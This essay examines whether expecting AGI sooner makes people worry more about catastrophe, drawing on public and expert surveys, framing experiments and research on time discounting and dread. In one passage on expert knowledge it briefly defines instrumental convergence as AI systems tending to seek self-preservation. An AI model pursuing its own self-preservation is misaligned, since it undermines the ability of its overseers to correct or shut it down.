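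Separate totals for timing and worry don't show whether the same people hold both views. In *thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, from the Imagining the Digital Future research centre at Elon University in the United States, 45% of the people canvassed thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and 48% thought it likely that AGI could pose an existential risk at some point. The share who held both views could be anywhere from 0%, if nobody who expected AGI by 2040 saw an existential risk, to 45%, if all of them did.

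*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025), a later analysis of the main AIMS surveys, covers a related question but does not consider when respondents expected AGI to arrive. It combines the answers of 2,401 Americans from 2021 and 2023. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was already widespread and predicted how people would treat it. The paper also averages the three AIMS answers about harm to oneself, other Americans and future generations into a measure of perceived threat.

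People who felt more threatened were slightly less likely to predict that AI would need advocates for its rights (a correlation of −0.18) or that its welfare would be an important social issue (−0.14). Threat scores were almost unrelated to whether respondents expected people to treat AI cruelly or exploit its labour (−0.01 for each). All respondents were told to imagine that sentient AI had already arrived, so these figures can't show whether people who expect it sooner feel more threatened.

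The data from the 2023 supplement are public, so anyone could calculate the missing correlation. If the true correlation were 0.1 or more, a sample of this size would give a statistically significant result about nine times in ten. The difficulty would be how to treat people who gave no future date. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, 20% said that AI was already sentient and 10% that it never would be. If similar shares of people answered the same way about AGI, leaving them out would discard nearly a third of the sample. That would exclude people who think AGI will never exist, and the argument's clearest prediction is that they should not fear a catastrophe from it.

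People who think AGI already exists cause the opposite problem. Recording their answer as "zero years" makes them the earliest group, so the argument would seem to imply that they worry most. But someone who thinks ChatGPT is AGI may find AGI less frightening because they have lived alongside it without a catastrophe. Researchers would need to analyse this group separately, and should preferably rely on the question about human-level AI, which is a clearer term than AGI.

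### What experts' answers can add

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about." Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that agreement with the statement was "highly correlated with other beliefs", although the statement does not appear in Field's diagram of the strongest correlations. The diagram includes correlations between the beliefs that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, and that people can always turn it off.

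A correlation between agreement with the "too far away" statement and other opinions about risk would be hard to interpret, because the statement is itself partly about worry. An engineer who expects AGI in 2030 and looks forward to it should disagree with the statement, since distance is not why she is calm. A philosopher who expects AGI in 2100 and already worries about it should also disagree. Experts who agree are saying both that AGI is far off and that they aren't worried about it, so they will tend to be less worried on other questions too. Field asked a separate question about timing, but it was about when people *should* build AGI, not when they will.

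In Field's results, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, such as an attack with a weapon designed with the help of a less capable AI.

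Safety researchers were much less likely than academics to call AGI too distant to worry about, and much less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics). Pooling the two professions would therefore produce a correlation between the answers even if there were none within either profession. There were also only about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

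Surveying the leaders of AI safety organisations would not solve this, because people rarely join the field unless something about AI already worries them. Suppose that 400 computer scientists are split into four groups of 100 who think AGI is near and very dangerous, near but not very dangerous, distant but very dangerous, or neither near nor very dangerous. Among these 400 people, expected date and perceived danger are unrelated. Now suppose that everyone except the last group goes into AI safety. In the field, half of the people who expect AGI soon consider it very dangerous, compared with all of those who expect it late. A survey of the field would find that people who expect AGI soon are *less* alarmed, purely because of who joined.

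If people went to work on AI safety only when they thought AGI was both near and very dangerous, a survey of them would find no link between expecting AGI sooner and worrying more, because they would all give the same answers. That result would not apply to the public, most of whom have never had to decide whether to work on AI safety.

### Enthusiasm, fear and knowledge

Enthusiasm for AI is the most obvious of the other factors that could distort the correlation between how soon people expect AGI and how much they worry. Someone who uses AI every day and enjoys it may expect AGI soon because she is impressed, and worry little because her experience has been good. This would make the correlation weaker than the effect of the expected date on people who fear AGI.

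The German study measured something close to enthusiasm with a scale of "AI readiness", which covers how well people understand AI and how confident they are in using it. Participants with higher scores thought the scenarios slightly more likely (a correlation of 0.09) and less risky (−0.18). This is the expected pattern, but it is so weak that controlling for AI readiness would only raise the correlation between likelihood and risk from 0.21 to about 0.23. Age cannot explain the link either, because older participants saw more risk but did not differ significantly from younger ones in how likely they thought the scenarios were.

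The American surveys contain similar hints. In the combined data of Pauketat and colleagues, people who thought that current AI can reason or feel, and who might therefore also expect AGI soon, felt slightly less threatened by AI than others did (a correlation of −0.15). In the 2023 supplement, people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more existential risk from AI, but they also felt distinctly more positive about AI and trusted it more. It seems that some people who hold this belief fear AI while others are delighted by it.

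Worry about AI could also cause people to expect AGI sooner. In the German study, participants rated the likelihood and the risk of the same scenarios, so their feelings about a scenario could easily have affected both ratings. Interviewing the same people several times could show which answer changed first. The AIMS surveys cannot show this, because each wave excluded everyone who had taken part before.

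Knowledge and media use could also influence both answers, though not always in the same direction. Field's experts were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23) if they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Experts and the public also differ in how they see AI's risks, benefits and value, according to *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), a later article from the German research programme. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expects slower progress than the experts do but is less positive about AI. If expecting AGI sooner made people worry more, and the groups differed only in their dates, the public would be more positive than the experts.

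In the combined AIMS data, Americans who more often used AI devices or followed AI in stories and news felt very slightly less threatened (−0.08). Yet Pauketat and colleagues found that the average American's reported exposure to AI and sense of threat both rose between 2021 and 2023. These results can both hold if frequent users are calmer than other people in any given year, but alarming news makes everyone more nervous from one year to the next. Similarly, expected dates might be unrelated to worry among people surveyed in the same month, even if a general shift towards earlier dates had made the whole public more worried.

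### How a real effect can disappear

Enthusiasm can hide the effect completely. In an invented example, 400 people rate their worry about AI catastrophe from 0 to 10.

| Group | Number of people | Expected arrival of AGI | Average worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | Soon | 3 |
| Alarmed people | 100 | Soon | 8 |
| Everyone else | 200 | Late | 5.5 |

The 200 people who expect AGI soon have an average worry of 5.5, the same as the 200 who expect it late, so the correlation between expected date and worry is zero. But suppose the alarmed people worry so much only because they think AGI is close, and their worry would drop from 8 to 5 if someone convinced them it was fifty years away. The expected date would then have a large effect on worry in a quarter of the population, even though the correlation is zero.

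A zero correlation could just as well mean that the date does not matter to anyone. One way to tell is to compare how much answers vary within each group. In the example, people who expect AGI soon are divided between calm and alarm. If those who expect it late are mostly moderately worried, answers will vary more among the 200 who expect it soon than among the 200 who expect it late. This would only hint that the date matters, since people who expect AGI soon may have thought about AI more and formed firmer opinions of every kind.

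A better test would compare people who think AGI would probably end badly with people who think it would be safe. The formula implies that the expected date should matter most to the first group and hardly at all to the second. The 2023 AIMS supplement allows a rough version of this comparison, because it asked respondents whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If the argument is right, expecting human-level AI sooner should have gone with greater concern about extinction mainly among respondents who doubted that humanity would have this control.

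## Whether telling people that AGI is near makes them worry more

When an experiment randomly assigns people to read that AGI will arrive early or late, differences in their enthusiasm for AI cannot hide an effect of the expected date on worry. Only one published experiment seems to have done this with anything close to AGI. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang found that Americans who read that AI would soon replace workers were not clearly more worried about job loss than those who read that this was decades away. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the argument that expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more, because the texts hardly changed people's expectations of when automation would happen, and the experiment measured worry about jobs, not catastrophe.

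### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival year of this "transformative AI", which the researchers also call human-level AI, was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no date.

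Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

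The researchers expected earlier dates to cause more concern, because a nearer event should feel less abstract. They report in their abstract that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

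### Conflicting accounts of the result

Accounts of the experiment disagree about how the forecasts affected worry. The UC Merced article states that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. But it later states that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

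Most of these statements are compatible because they compare different groups. If only the 2060 text significantly raised worry, the 2060 group differed from the control group by more than chance would easily produce, but it may not have differed that much from the 2026 group. The invented results below would match the abstract and most of the university's account. They assume 610 people in each group and measure worry in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers vary from person to person.

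| Comparison | Invented difference in worry | Smallest significant difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 text and control | +0.09 SD | 0.11 SD | No |
| 2030 text and control | +0.08 SD | 0.11 SD | No |
| 2060 text and control | +0.13 SD | 0.11 SD | Yes |
| All three texts and control | +0.10 SD | 0.09 SD | Yes |
| 2060 text and 2026 text | +0.04 SD | 0.11 SD | No |

Most likely, therefore, each text raised worry a little and the date made no detectable difference. Average worry may have been higher in the 2060 group than in the 2026 group, as ScienceBlog's account implies, but the abstract reports no such difference, and one could easily arise by chance.

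An experiment of this size could also miss a small effect. It would give a significant result about 80% of the time if the true difference between two groups were 0.16 standard deviations, but less than a third of the time if the difference were 0.08.

### Why the date made so little difference

The 2060 text gave the most revealing result of the three, because the people who read it worried more than the control group. According to ScienceBlog, the worry question concerned job loss within the next decade. Someone who believed that transformative AI would arrive in 2060 should have thought most jobs safe until 2034, and so worried no more than the control group, and perhaps less.

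Four explanations for the weak effect of the dates predict different results.

| Explanation | 2026 text | 2060 text |
|---|---|---|
| People already expected AI soon | Little change in worry | Less worry, if they believed the date |
| People distrusted early forecasts | Little change in worry | No change, or less worry if they had expected AI sooner |
| People took any forecast as news that AI threatens jobs | More worry | About equally more worry |
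| People had fixed views about jobs | No change | No change |
| Reported result | No significant change | More worry |

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that many Americans already expected human-level AI by 2028. For them, a forecast of 2026 is only two years earlier, and a forecast of 2030 is slightly later. But the 2060 text should have reassured them, because it put the date more than three decades later.

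Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since someone whose office had changed little by March 2024 had reason to doubt that machines would replace most of her colleagues by 2026. However, credibility alone cannot explain why worry rose, because accepting the 2060 date gave people no new reason to fear for jobs in the next ten years. They would also have had to accept that AI would take jobs while ignoring the date. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers did not test how much people's trust in the forecasts affected their answers.

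The pooled rise in worry fits well with the idea that people took any forecast as news that AI threatens jobs, in which case the date would not matter much. But the texts also listed professions that AI could replace, such as nurses and teachers. Unless the control group read the same list without a year, the list alone may have raised worry.

The researchers describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Zhang had already concluded in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. Stubborn beliefs would explain why support for policies did not change in 2024, but not why worry rose.

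The experiment is therefore evidence that worry about jobs is not completely fixed, and it suggests that expecting AGI early is at most part of the explanation. It does not show whether readers disbelieved the early dates or believed them and did not care.

### A forecast is not a belief

The argument is about what people believe, and the texts seem to have changed those beliefs very little. UC Merced and ScienceBlog both report that reading a forecast made participants think automation might come somewhat sooner, but did not change their expectations much. If the 2026 and 2060 groups ended up expecting automation at about the same time, we would expect them to have similar levels of worry.

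If expecting automation ten years sooner raises worry by 0.2 SD, and the texts left the 2026 and 2060 groups only two years apart in their expectations, the groups' worry would differ by 0.04 SD. Menon and Zhang would have needed about 10,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Their result is good evidence that reading one forecast does not make people much more worried, but poor evidence about whether actually coming to expect AGI sooner does.

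Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If people believe a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, those who expected it in 2060 should worry more and those who expected it in 2026 should worry less, so average worry might not change. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that reactions to information about automation depend on what people believed beforehand. Most of their respondents in the US and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, and reading about research on the likely effects made respondents less concerned on average.

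Researchers can look for such opposite changes by asking people what they expect before giving them anything to read. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) did this in a survey of full-time employees in the US and Japan in May and June 2024. Participants estimated the share of jobs that generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. Some then read that a well-known study put the share at 14%, while others read that one put it at 47%, and they all gave new estimates. In both countries, participants moved their estimates towards the figure they had read.

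People revised their longer-term estimates more than their short-term ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, which funded the survey. In Japan, participants moved their one-year estimates by only about 3% of the gap between their first answer and the study's figure. At that rate, someone who expected AI to replace 5% of jobs within a year, and then read the study's figure of 47%, would have raised her estimate to about 6.3%.

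Indeed Hiring Lab attributes this to people relying more on experts when they are less sure themselves. That would help explain why a forecast for 2060 had more effect than one for 2026, since most people have a fairly firm idea of what their workplace will look like in two years. But the text gave no date for the 14% or 47%, so a participant could accept that AI will eventually replace 47% of jobs and still think hardly any will go within a year.

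### What moves opinion more than a date

Descriptions of what AI will do to the economy have a clearer effect on opinion than the dates in Menon and Zhang's study did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). A control group read no statement, and everyone else read one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation. The optimistic statement was that AI would bring new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one was that it would bring fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Each statement also included promises of matching policies.

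In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Participants also wrote two arguments for or against intervention, which the researchers classified using an AI model. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
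| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The rise of 12.1 points does not measure worry, because people who have just read about job losses may mention them simply because the words are fresh in their minds. The change in demand for intervention is harder to explain this way, and it followed the direction of each statement's argument. So views about AI and work can change, even though being given a date for AGI barely changed them.

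This conflicts with Menon and Zhang's null result on policy less than it may seem to. Battiston and colleagues' groups were more than four times as large, so their experiment could detect smaller effects. With 610 people per group, the pessimistic statement's effect of 6.7 points would have been statistically significant only about two times in three. Battiston and colleagues' statements also included promises of political action, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts were forecasts.

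When Battiston and colleagues asked which policies people preferred, the pattern was less clear. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, a category that included a universal income. The greater demand for intervention also did not lead to more action. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only around 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about three points.

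### Job loss, catastrophe and the size of the dose

Results about job loss might not apply to catastrophe. A 40-year-old who read in 2024 that AI would replace workers in 2060 could expect to have retired by then, but an AI catastrophe that year would still threaten her life. The difference between 2026 and 2060 should therefore matter less to her worry about catastrophe than to her worry about her job. But people already know what losing a job involves, and many have never considered extinction from AI. A forecast about AGI might therefore change their view of catastrophe more than their view of job loss, or might not make them think of catastrophe at all.

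One short text is also little exposure compared with years of news about AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more involved exercise, though not about AGI. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. The risk felt more personally relevant to them than to people who read an expert's story on the same topic, by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. Policy attitudes moved by 0.54 SD for satellites but only 0.16 SD for science funding. A more involved exercise can therefore make a risk feel more relevant without changing opinions to the same degree. However, the researchers did not vary when the event would happen.

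*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examined a much longer treatment, a talk, discussion and question session at Harvard University in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Some people's estimates can therefore change a lot in an evening. But the respondents had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the event offered many arguments besides any about dates, so the study doesn't show that hearing a nearer date for AGI would change people's estimates.

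Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same early forecast, 2026, because that year has arrived. Americans have meanwhile become more pessimistic about jobs. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, and the share among people aged 65 and over rose from 58% to 63%. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average US worker now sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A forecast of imminent job losses might seem more credible today than it did in March 2024, or it might add less to people's existing fears.

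### The missing experiment on catastrophe

No published experiment seems to have varied the date people are told AGI will arrive and then measured their fear of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of their headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme of their messages, but neither study varied the date. A commenter on the forum post *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which reports a test of arguments about AI risk, conjectured that many unworried people would worry much more if they accepted short timelines.

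A public registry of social science trials lists two newer experiments on related beliefs. *Anticipating AI* studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, and was due to run until the end of September 2026. Its researchers are keeping the design hidden so that participants cannot find it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* was scheduled for June 2026 and combines three video conditions with information about capital, among other things. Its main outcomes cover jobs, income, redistribution and regulation, but not catastrophe.

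An experiment on worry about catastrophe could avoid deceiving participants by using real forecasts. One group could read that the median forecast on Metaculus was 2033, and another that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 2050 if AGI arrives this century. Before reading the forecast, participants would say when they expected AGI and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Afterwards, they would say again when they expected AGI, to show whether the forecast had changed their beliefs. They would also rate their worry about catastrophe and estimate its probability within their lifetime. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD in worry.

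## How delay changes the weight people give to a harm

Economists and psychologists have found over decades of research that most people give a harm less weight the later it comes. A nearer date for AGI could therefore worry people more even if they thought a catastrophe no more likely. But delay has a much weaker effect on the weight people give to harms than to gains, and some people would rather have a bad thing sooner. Most of this research does not mention AI, and nearly all of it concerns harms to the person choosing, not to future generations.

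### Three formulas for discounting

In 2026, a harm that is certain to happen in 2030 is 4 years away, and an equally bad one that is certain to happen in 2060 is 34 years away. A person who discounts future harms gives the later one less weight, and how much less depends on the formula that describes her discounting.

Under exponential discounting, the weight of a harm *t* years away is

weight = 1/(1 + r)^t,

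where *r* is the discount rate. If *r* is 3%, each extra year of delay divides the weight by 1.03, and thirty extra years divide it by 1.03^30, or about 2.4. At 10% a year, they divide it by about 17. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this model in a five-page article in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Other economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like the formula for compound interest.

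Hyperbolic discounting uses a different formula,

weight = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger *k* means steeper discounting. With *k* at 0.1, the 2030 harm has a weight of 1/1.4 and the 2060 harm a weight of 1/4.4, so the nearer one weighs about three times as much. Here a year matters less the further off it is. Moving a harm from 34 years away to 33 raises its weight by about 2%, while moving it from 4 years away to 3 raises it by about 8%. Under exponential discounting at 3%, both changes raise it by 3%.

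The economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An outcome that happens now has a weight of 1, and an outcome at any later time has a weight of

weight = βδ^t.

The number δ represents a steady discount rate (it is 1/1.03 for a rate of 3%). The number β, which is less than 1 for someone with present bias, further reduces the weight of everything that does not happen now, by the same proportion for every delay. The table below uses a β of 0.6, as in an example Laibson plotted.

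| Formula | Weight of the 2030 harm | Weight of the 2060 harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3% a year | 0.89 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Exponential, 10% a year | 0.68 | 0.04 | 17 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, 3% a year | 0.53 | 0.22 | 2.4 |

A change from 2060 to 2030 is much larger than any shift in the surveys of the American public, which suggest that the expected date has stayed near 2028. For someone who expected AGI in 2028 when asked in 2018, and still does in 2026, the wait has fallen from ten years to two. This would raise the weight of a catastrophe in 2028 by 27% at a discount rate of 3%, by 67% under the hyperbolic formula, and by 114% at a rate of 10%. A person could therefore have become more worried without changing her mind about AGI, though not dramatically so at the lower rates.

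### Present bias

It might seem that present bias makes a catastrophe in 2030 more pressing than one in 2060. In Laibson's formula it does not, because neither harm happens now. β reduces both weights by the same proportion and cancels when they are compared:

βδ^4 / βδ^34 = 1/δ^30.

At 3% a year the ratio is 2.4, whether β is 0.6 or 1.

Present bias matters when someone has to give up something now to be safer later. Suppose a safety measure would lower a woman's wellbeing by 10 units today and spare her a loss of 15 units in four years. Discounted at 3% a year, that future loss weighs 13.3 units today, so without present bias she would support the measure. With β at 0.6, the loss weighs only 8.0 units, so she would oppose it.

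Now suppose the measure would start next year, with the loss four years after that. Both the cost and the loss are in the future, so β reduces both. The cost weighs 5.8 units and the loss 7.8, so she agrees to the measure. But when next year comes, the cost is immediate again and she changes her mind. Laibson describes the same pattern in people who plan to start saving next year and then put it off for another year. He argues that many protect themselves by keeping money where they cannot easily spend it, such as in a pension.

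Present bias could therefore explain why someone who worries about AI does little about it. It could explain why she would worry more about a catastrophe in 2030 than about one in 2060 only if 2030 counted as "now". Laibson's formula doesn't fix the length of a period. If the present period lasted five years, β would reduce only the weight of the 2060 harm, and the 2030 harm would weigh about 4 times as much as the 2060 harm instead of 2.4 times. Few people would call four years "now", but someone who believes that dangerous AGI already exists might well see the harm as immediate.

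Researchers also use "present bias" more loosely, for any discount rate that falls as the delay grows. The hyperbolic formula has this property, so a harm gains weight faster in the last few years before it is expected. Someone who discounts this way could become noticeably more worried as the expected date of AGI approaches, even if they give a harm no extra weight for being immediate.

### What choices about money show

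Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants in the United States chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the researchers raised the later amount to $600 and then to $750. People elsewhere chose between amounts in their own currency that were similar shares of a typical monthly household income. All participants also chose between paying now and paying later.

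People in every country discounted the future. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), the average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation, so most of it was among people in the same country.

The researchers counted someone as present-biased if she preferred, for example, $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one. At most about 40% of participants showed this pattern. The test used only a few amounts of money, so it could easily have missed milder cases. All the choices were hypothetical, although Ruggeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such answers resembled real decisions.

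A choice of this kind does not show why someone prefers the earlier money. A person who expects prices to double within a year has a good reason to take $500 now, and people in countries with hyperinflation discounted gains very steeply. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a later outcome, from time preference, which is a preference for having wellbeing sooner for its own sake. They found "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates. The estimates varied partly because the studies used different questions, and partly because no single rate can represent all the reasons people have for discounting.

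Uncertainty about staying alive is one of those reasons. Frederick and colleagues quote the economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spent freely because they might not live long. A 75-year-old could care little about an AI catastrophe in 2060 for the same reason. But the rational reading of the argument relies on the formula for lifetime risk, which already allows for the chance that she will be dead by then. Counting that chance again in her discount rate would give the catastrophe too little weight. To support the psychological reading, researchers need to show that people give a delayed harm less weight even when they are certain they will experience it.

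Choices about money are poor evidence of how delay changes the weight people give to a harm. Someone who can save and borrow may choose between payment dates by comparing interest rates, whatever her own attitude to time, but a harm such as a toothache can't be invested. Most research on discounting has also studied gains, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a loss.

### People discount losses less than gains

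Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, compared gains and losses of money, air quality and health in three studies of 65, 118 and 146 American volunteers recruited online. In the first study, participants chose between winning $250 immediately and winning various amounts in a year, which showed how much money in a year they valued as highly as $250 now. They made similar choices about a parking fine. The second study added illness and recovery. The table shows the average answers for money from the first study and for health from the second.

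| Outcome | Now | Equivalent in a year | People who did not discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining money | $250 | $337.50 | 0% |
| Losing money | $250 | $265 | 28% |
| Better health | 12 weeks | 21.2 weeks | 7% |
| Worse health | 12 weeks | 11.9 weeks | 43% |

Under the hyperbolic formula, these answers give a *k* of 0.35 for gaining money, 0.06 for losing it and almost zero for illness. If the same values applied over decades, a gain in 2030 would weigh about 5.4 times as much as the same gain in 2060. A loss of money in 2030 would weigh about 2.5 times as much as the same loss in 2060, and an illness would weigh about the same in either year.

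When asked about illness, 57% of participants preferred to be ill later, while the other 43% either did not mind when it happened or preferred it sooner. Nearer harms therefore weighed more for a small majority, but the opposite preferences of others cancelled this out in the average.

Forecasts about AGI involve delays much longer than one year. In their third study, Hardisty and Weber asked half the participants about a delay of one year and the other half about ten. On average, people considered 28 days of bad air starting immediately as unpleasant as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years. That corresponds to a *k* of about 0.2 over one year and 0.1 over ten. People therefore did discount an unpleasant experience over a longer delay. With a *k* of 0.1, a harm in 2030 weighs about three times as much as one in 2060. However, a month of bad air is very different from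 the end of humanity, so people may not discount the two in the same way.

It is common around the world for people to discount delayed gains more than delayed losses, which researchers call the sign effect. For example, someone might take $500 now over $550 in a year, but also pay $500 now to avoid paying $550 in a year. Ruggeri and colleagues found this pattern in about 40% of participants, and it was the most common inconsistency in 49 of the 61 countries.

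A person's impatience for gains is also a poor predictor of how they treat losses. In each of Hardisty and Weber's three studies, discounting of money gains did not correlate significantly with discounting of money losses. But people who strongly discounted money losses tended to do the same with bad air in two of the studies, and with illness in the one that included it. People who are impatient for gains may therefore be no less concerned than others about a harm in 2060.

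All these scenarios were hypothetical, and participants may have inferred from the range of options which answers were reasonable. Hardisty and Weber warn against treating their figures as people's true discount rates. The difference between gains and losses is more reliable than the rates, since it appeared in all three studies and for every kind of outcome.

### Dread

People do not always put harms off, partly because waiting for them is unpleasant. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, calls this feeling dread. He asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to avoid a painful but non-lethal electric shock that would come after various delays. On average, they would pay 1.23 times as much to avoid a shock due in a year as to avoid an immediate one, and 1.84 times as much to avoid one due in ten years. The same students gave less weight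 to losses of money the longer they were delayed.

Loewenstein found a similar result for an unpleasant job. He asked 37 people how much they would need to be paid immediately to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. They wanted $30 on average to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year, and only two people asked for less when the job was a year away. Earlier experiments had shown that people and rats often choose to get a real shock immediately rather than wait for it.

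Chris Dawson and Samuel Johnson reached a related conclusion in *Dread Aversion and Economic Preferences*, estimating from economic survey data that people dread a future loss more than they enjoy anticipating an equal gain. This would help produce the sign effect, because both feelings make people discount less and dread is the stronger of the two. According to PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty*, Dawson and Johnson wanted to explain why risk-averse people are often also unwilling to wait. They found that people who feel more dread are more impatient, which they attribute to a wish to spend less time thinking about what could go wrong.

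In Loewenstein's model, a delay has two opposite effects. It adds to the time a person spends dreading the harm, but it also lets her discount the harm itself. Starting from an immediate harm, a short delay makes matters worse overall if

(α/f) × (1 − e^(−fL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

Here α measures how vividly she can imagine the harm, *f* is how quickly dread fades when the harm is further away, *r* is her discount rate and *L* is how long the harm lasts. The left side is the extra dread, and the right side is the benefit of delaying the harm.

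If α is 0.05, *f* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.03, the left side is about 0.00014 and the right side about 0.00008 for a harm that lasts one day, so she would rather have it sooner. For a harm that lasts forty years, the left side is 0.49 and the right side 0.70, so she would rather have it later. The length matters because she mainly dreads the beginning of a long harm, while the rest is still far in the future.

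Loewenstein concludes that people will always put off a permanent harm, such as losing a leg. But his formula allows an exception: if α is greater than *f*, the left side is greater than 1 for a permanent harm, and the person would prefer to have it sooner. Some evidence suggests that such cases exist. In *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice*, Harris (2012) found that people preferred to lose an irreplaceable photo or a good friend now rather than in the future, and both losses are permanent. Death is different because a person who dies in a catastrophe cannot later be glad that it is over.

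Dread can make people want to get a harm over with sooner and also make nearer harms more worrying. In Loewenstein's model, dread grows as the harm approaches. With one set of figures, a woman would rather have a brief pain today than in four years, because waiting would mean four years of dread. With the same figures, a pain four years away would cause her about twenty times as much dread today as one 34 years away. When Loewenstein asked students how much they would pay to avoid a shock, their answers reflected all the dread they expected to feel before it happened, whereas a poll about worry measures only what people feel now.

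Someone might therefore pay more to avoid a shock in ten years than one today, yet hardly worry about the later one until the ninth year. So experiments on dread count against the premise as a claim about preferences, but not as a claim about present worry. Loewenstein assumed that dread grows as the event approaches, following the economist Herbert S. Jevons, who had described looking forward to a holiday. Later experiments on pain fit this assumption for most people, though a minority disliked pain most at a moderate delay.

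### Psychological distance and abstract thinking

Delay can also change how people imagine a harm. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) proposes that people think more abstractly about an event the more distant it feels, whether in time or in some other way. A year before a wedding, a guest may think of love and well-dressed people, but the day before, she may think about how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

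Under construal level theory, delay changes how a person imagines an event, whereas discounting can reduce the weight she gives it without changing how she imagines it. A father might think of an AI catastrophe in 2060 as "humanity losing control", but if he came to expect it in 2030, he might picture his daughter's school during a power failure.

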